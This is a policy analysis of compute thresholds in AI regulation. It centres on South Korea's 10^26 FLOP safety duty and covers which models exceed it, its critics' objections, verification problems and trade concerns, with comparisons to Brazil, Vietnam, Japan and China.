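Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 uses the term "systemic risk", as the EU does, but attaches no compute figure to it. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. In 2025 a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies began examining it, and the bill would return to the Senate if the Chamber changed it substantially.

The Senate's text defines a general-purpose AI system by its large-scale training data and its ability to perform many different tasks, including some its developer did not specifically train it for. It defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects of general-purpose or generative AI that significantly affect individual and social fundamental rights. Before offering a system with such risk commercially, a developer would have to describe the model, document its tests and record the risks it could not remove.

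This definition is based on consequences, so even an exact compute total would not settle whether the duties applied. The bill would leave much of the detail to a national system of regulators coordinated by Brazil's data protection authority. The regulators could simplify or waive duties in light of the risk and the state of technology. They might use training compute as evidence, but they could also use the number of users or test results. The Senate's approach lets them adapt to new kinds of AI without an amendment, but a developer could not confidently identify its duties before training, and perhaps not until the regulators had issued rules or examined its system.

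### Applying the tests to Model M

Model M's training compute is between 9.8 × 10^25 and 11.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, depending on what the developer counts. Suppose the developer offers it as a general-purpose chatbot in all four countries and keeps the parameters private.

| Text | Status | Is Model M in the special category? |
|---|---|---|
| China, scholars' draft | Not enacted | Probably, but the authorities would decide |
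| China, 2024 safety framework | Guidance | Unclear without a figure |
| Japan, ruling-party outline | Not enacted | The government would decide |
| Japan, AI promotion act | In force | No; there is no such category |
| Vietnam, digital technology law | AI chapter annulled from 1 March 2026 | Very likely, once it had many users |
| Vietnam, October 2025 draft | Replaced by a different text | Unclear without a figure |
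| Vietnam, AI law and Decree 142 | In force | The model alone has no risk class; the chatbot does |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in 2024 | The authorities would have to judge its effects |

The developer can be certain how the law treats Model M itself only under the laws now in force in Japan and Vietnam, because compute is irrelevant to them. Under the scholars' draft in China, the developer could be certain only if it released the model as free and open-source AI, which would exempt it.

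In Vietnam, the developer still has to classify the chatbot. It is probably at least medium-risk, since that class includes systems that may confuse people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Other systems built on Model M could fall into different classes. One that a hospital builds to decide which patients need urgent treatment could be high-risk, while an internal tool for sorting photographs might be low-risk.

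A numerical threshold would not necessarily give the developer certainty either. If Vietnam had kept its October draft and set the threshold at 10^25, Model M would clearly have been above it, but if it had chosen 10^26, it would also have needed a rule for counting training compute.

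## Whether the 10^26 threshold picks out the right AI

When the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, the South Korean government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the safety duty, Asia News Network reported. But outside estimates suggest that at least two models, both from the American company xAI, had passed the compute criterion's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs by the summer of 2025.

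### Which models exceed the threshold

The estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. In mid-2025, it listed xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOPs. In a 2026 summary, it listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, or five times the Korean threshold.

The mid-2025 list has 33 models above the EU's 10^25, but only two with figures above 10^26, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is close to a guess. Epoch AI considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. The list gives no figure for several other leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

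Most developers don't publish their training compute. Where Epoch AI knows little about a language model's size, data or chips, it may infer the compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25, and if that figure is too low by the same factor, the model used 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The estimates for Grok 3 rest on better evidence, such as the chips xAI used and how long they ran. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, even the database's most reliable entries may be wrong by a factor of three, but Grok 3 would still be above the threshold, at about 1.5 × 10^26, if its compute were overestimated by that much.

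Nobody outside the AI companies seems to have a reliable count of the models above 10^26 in late 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 for 2027. Since the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, it would be surprising if most of the best American models were still below the threshold.

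MSIT's statement in January concerned all three conditions, so it doesn't strictly contradict these estimates. The ministry may have judged that Grok 4 didn't meet the technology or risk condition, but those conditions would then be much stricter than they look, since the model was about six months old at the time and had many users. A simpler explanation is that MSIT relied on what developers had disclosed. The ministry doesn't seem to have explained its view or published a new one since.

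### How far Korean models are from it

The government supports Korean companies that build large models with their own technology, through what it calls the national foundation-model project. Three teams passed the project's first evaluation in January 2026. By the developers' own figures for active parameters and training tokens, the formula C = 6ND gives these totals for their models:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Share of 10^26 |
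|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 33 billion | About 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.0% |
| K-EXAONE (LG AI Research) | 23 billion | About 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.5% |
| Solar Open (Upstage) | 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4% |

These totals leave out post-training and synthetic data, but even if they were doubled, no model would exceed 4% of the threshold. The models are also well below the EU figure. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which is why A.X K1 used so little training compute for a model with 519 billion parameters.

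A Korean developer would need about 50 times A.X K1's compute to reach the 10^26 threshold. If it increased its compute fivefold a year, in line with the leading companies, it would get there in about two and a half years, in mid-2028.

The government wants to go faster. In July, MSIT told the president that it planned to have a model among the world's ten best by the end of 2026 and then aim for the very top, according to 정 (2026), in *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다*. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, describes growing questions about how the government evaluates the project's models and whether they can compete. But at the end of September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that the project would continue and that Korea should attempt frontier AI as well, as ETNews (2026) reported.

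Computing capacity may not be the obstacle for long. SK, GS, Naver and others plan gigawatt-scale data centres in Korea as part of a KRW 550 trillion private investment programme. The largest known AI data centre, an American site that draws about 1.1 gigawatts, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four days.

### The case for compute as a first filter

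In the classic defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute can be measured early and is hard to game. A developer can stay below a limit on benchmark scores by making its model do badly on the benchmark without making it less capable. If the developer cuts compute but keeps the same design and training method, it gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

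Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about US$70 million, compared with US$7 million for 10^25. They assume a low rental price of US$1.80 an hour for an H100, and their figure implies that the chips run at about 70% of peak speed. At a more typical 40%, the cost would be about US$125 million. By the same method, Upstage's run comes to less than US$2 million. Any company that reaches the Korean threshold can therefore afford to write a risk assessment, and a start-up like Upstage is far below the threshold.

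Defenders of compute thresholds call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, but good enough to trigger cheap, provisional requirements until someone has tested the model itself. Other laws use crude proxies too. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users, although some smaller platforms are surely more harmful.

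The Korean duty fits this approach fairly well. Crossing the threshold leads mainly to risk management and a report to MSIT, and CCIA, a critic of the duty, concedes that the requirements are "not onerous" and match what the industry already does voluntarily. Korea is weaker on the next step, because its rules give little indication of what MSIT does with a report that reveals a serious risk. The EU has an office that can follow up with its own evaluations.

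### More capability from less compute

CCIA's main technical objection is that compute is an increasingly outdated proxy for risk. It argues that as models become more efficient, developers will get advanced capabilities from far less compute. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which would not be subject to the duty purely because its developer used so little compute.

The DeepSeek-V3 example is weaker than it looks, because the American models it competed with were also below the Korean threshold. DeepSeek-V3 took about 4% of the threshold amount, and Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only the EU's lower threshold would have covered the two American models but not DeepSeek-V3.

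Still, as training methods improve, a fixed threshold can miss models as able as those it once covered. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model as able as one that took 2 × 10^26 FLOPs in 2026 would then take about 2.2 × 10^25 in 2028, which is below the threshold, so its developer would have no duty. Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress and not evasion, and that regulators can lower the threshold as it happens. Leading developers also benefit from better methods and tend to use the compute they save to train more capable models, so the most advanced models should mostly remain above a high threshold.

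Whether that reply is good enough depends on the purpose of the duty. If MSIT wants to know about the most advanced AI because nobody yet understands its dangers, it matters little that older abilities come to require less compute. If the worry is a particular ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, then a model that has it and took little compute to train is as dangerous as one that took far more, and possibly more dangerous because more people can build it. The decree's technology condition suggests the first purpose, and its risk condition suggests the second.

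### Distillation and computation at the time of use

A developer can also make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute, for example through distillation, where a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The teacher's developer may still have the duty under Article 32, but if it doesn't offer the teacher in Korea, neither model comes under that article. Even a thorough assessment of the teacher reveals little about the student's safeguards, since a student can learn to solve chemistry problems without learning when to refuse them.

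A provider can also make a model more capable by spending more computation on each answer. "Reasoning" models such as o3 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 5 × 10^13 FLOPs to write 500 tokens and a hundred times as much to write 50,000. On a difficult problem, the longer attempt may succeed where the shorter one fails. This computation does not count as training, so a provider could make its product considerably more capable after release without adding to the training total. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had also disrupted its own method, because their benchmark scores were no longer a good guide to their training compute.

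The Korean draft notice accounts better for the training that teaches a model to reason than Heim and Koessler's proposal does, because it counts post-training, while they would count only the first large run. They had good reasons in 2024. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to training compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and developers repeat it too often to measure it each time. But they also cite evidence that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The Korean draft counts the operations used in post-training but doesn't adjust for how much they improve the model. A model with 6 × 10^25 FLOPs of pre-training and another 14% of post-training has a total of 6.8 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold however much the second stage improved it.

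GPT-5 shows that the newest model isn't always the one with the most training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less for it than for GPT-4.5 because improving post-training was a quicker way to improve the product. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds an economic reason. A run of 10^27 FLOPs would probably have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. GPT-4.5's total is so uncertain that GPT-5 could have been on either side of the Korean threshold.

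Epoch AI's comparison concerns the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Under the Korean draft, which model ranks higher in compute might therefore depend on which experiments made a material contribution. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. OpenAI has since released that model but doesn't seem to have published its training compute.

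### Checking the developer's figure

Outsiders mostly can't yet verify training compute, though Heim and Koessler count verifiability as one of its advantages. Ansari finds that rules in the EU and the US have relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking that a total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every run. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) also notes that the exact figures are often proprietary.

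Some checks are possible now. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also recognise training from patterns of power and network use; in one set of tests that Ansari cites, it was right 95% of the time. But it has not been systematically tested against customers who disguise their work, and one cloud company's records don't show what a customer did elsewhere, including on the customer's own machines. Counters built into the chips would be harder to avoid, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and that getting enough of them into use would take another four years.

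Korea has the additional problem that the companies most likely to exceed the threshold train abroad, often on chips they own. There may be no independent cloud provider to ask and no site that a Korean inspector can visit. MSIT could still demand documents, but it ordinarily won't do so during the grace period.

Public information can be enough to identify a model far above the threshold, and Epoch AI used it to conclude that Grok 4 had very probably passed 10^26. Near the threshold, a regulator has to trust the developer. This is a poor argument for replacing compute with capability tests, because those also need the developer's cooperation. A regulator would also find it harder to tell whether a test had shown a model's full capability than whether 30,000 chips had run for 100 days.

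### A fixed figure and a growing number of models

If the threshold stays at 10^26, the number of models above it will grow quickly. Epoch AI's 2025 projection for 2030 is 235 notable models, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. These figures exclude new versions built from an existing model, so MSIT could receive more reports than that. Reaching the threshold would also become cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a trend in which the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. This would reduce their US$70 million figure to about US$18 million after four years, which a well-funded start-up or a university consortium could afford.

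This objection supports a higher threshold, whereas the argument from better algorithms supports a lower one. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both arguments but offer no formula for balancing them. A government has to decide whether it is more worried about missing dangerous models or about reading hundreds of reports on ordinary ones. California has an annual review, which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) attributes to the concern that more and more developers will come into scope. CCIA asked MSIT to put a periodic review into the Korean decree too. That is one of its better suggestions, and it would help whether the threshold should rise or fall.

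### The critics' alternatives

ITIF would abolish the threshold. It calls compute "too blunt and unreliable" to be the main test, because compute measures the resources that went into a model rather than what happens when people use it. ITIF also says that different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute, so a figure suited to language models may miss powerful image models. Epoch AI's list supports this, since in mid-2025 it had no image generator above 10^25, a tenth of the Act's threshold. But the harm people fear most from image generators is deception, and the Act's labelling duties apply to them whatever their compute.

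ITIF proposes that Korea's AI Safety Institute evaluate AI after release instead. The institute would test deployed models in sensitive fields, track failures and publish its findings. It could learn things that can't be inferred from training compute, such as how a model that did well in the laboratory behaves in a hospital. However, it couldn't test everything, so it would need some way to choose, and it would find a catastrophic flaw only after the public had access to the model. Korea could do both, using a compute threshold to choose which models to examine before release and incident reports to choose which to examine afterwards.

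CCIA also preferred a test based on capabilities. If MSIT kept the threshold, CCIA wanted it to apply to base models and exempt fine-tuned versions. That would spare companies that adapt someone else's model, but it would also exempt the stage of training that now produces some of the largest gains.

When the law took effect, several Korean civil-society groups, including the human rights lawyers' association Minbyun, complained that it contained almost nothing to protect people harmed by AI. The safety duty is easy to criticize on those grounds, because the law's own ministry thought it applied to no model in the world. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have made about 30 models subject to the duty by mid-2025. But it would do little for the people these groups mainly had in mind, such as patients and loan applicants, because a hospital or a bank can treat them badly with a very small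 model. The law's rules on high-impact AI matter much more to them.

### A duty that falls on foreign companies

For now the safety duty can apply only to foreign companies. The models that outside estimates place above 10^26 are American, and Korean models are at about 2% of that threshold or less. CCIA argues that the threshold therefore risks discriminating against American companies while leaving out their Korean and Chinese competitors, and that this could conflict with South Korea's commitments under WTO rules and its free trade agreement with the US (KORUS).

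The argument has some basis in the WTO's agreement on services, under which a rule that is identical for everyone can still be discriminatory if it shifts the conditions of competition in favour of domestic suppliers. An American company would have to show that its model and a Korean one with a fiftieth of the compute are "like services", which is plausible if customers choose between them. It would then have to show that the duty puts it at a disadvantage. CCIA's own remark that the requirements are not onerous would make that harder to show, as would the origin of the figure, which MSIT took from an American executive order and which California now uses. Korea could also argue that the rule falls under the agreement's exception for protecting human life.

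Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would make the group of covered companies more varied. Epoch AI's list includes models between 10^25 and 10^26 from ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. The lower threshold would still cover no Korean model, so CCIA's complaint about domestic competitors would remain.

So far this seems to be a lobbying argument, not a trade dispute. In a joint statement with the US in November 2025, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital rules, but the examples in the statement were network fees and online platforms. No one appears to have filed a formal complaint about Article 32. The bigger trade quarrel over AI in 2026 was about a US restriction, imposed in June, on exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Ha Jung-woo, who runs Korea's national AI strategy council day to day, cited it as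 a reason for the country to keep building its own models. If that effort succeeds, a Korean company will eventually have to meet the Article 32 duty too, and the charge of discrimination will be much weaker.

### What the two added conditions can and can't fix

The decree's technology and risk conditions are vague, but they should reduce over-inclusion. Grok 3 may already be an example. It was trained with more than four times the threshold compute, but by late 2026 its developer could well argue that its technology is no longer state of the art.

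The two conditions cannot reduce under-inclusion, because each can only remove models that passed the compute threshold. Suppose 12 models on the Korean market are dangerous, and seven of them exceed 10^26, along with three harmless ones. If MSIT judged the two conditions perfectly, the duty would cover only the seven dangerous models above the threshold, and the other five dangerous models would still be exempt. If it judged them badly, the duty might cover only five or six of the seven.

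MSIT's plans could produce such a case. The ministry intends to launch a general-purpose chatbot, built on Korean models, with free, unlimited use for everyone in the country, and to turn it into a personal AI agent from 2027. Suppose a successor to A.X K1 takes ten times as much compute, reaches the world's top ten and powers this service. Its technology would arguably be state of the art, and with millions of people relying on it to apply for benefits and manage their affairs, it could well pose a broad and serious risk. But at 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, a fifth of the threshold, it would be exempt from the safety duty. To cover it, the government would have to lower the threshold or add another way to apply the duty that doesn't depend on compute, such as a power to designate individual models.
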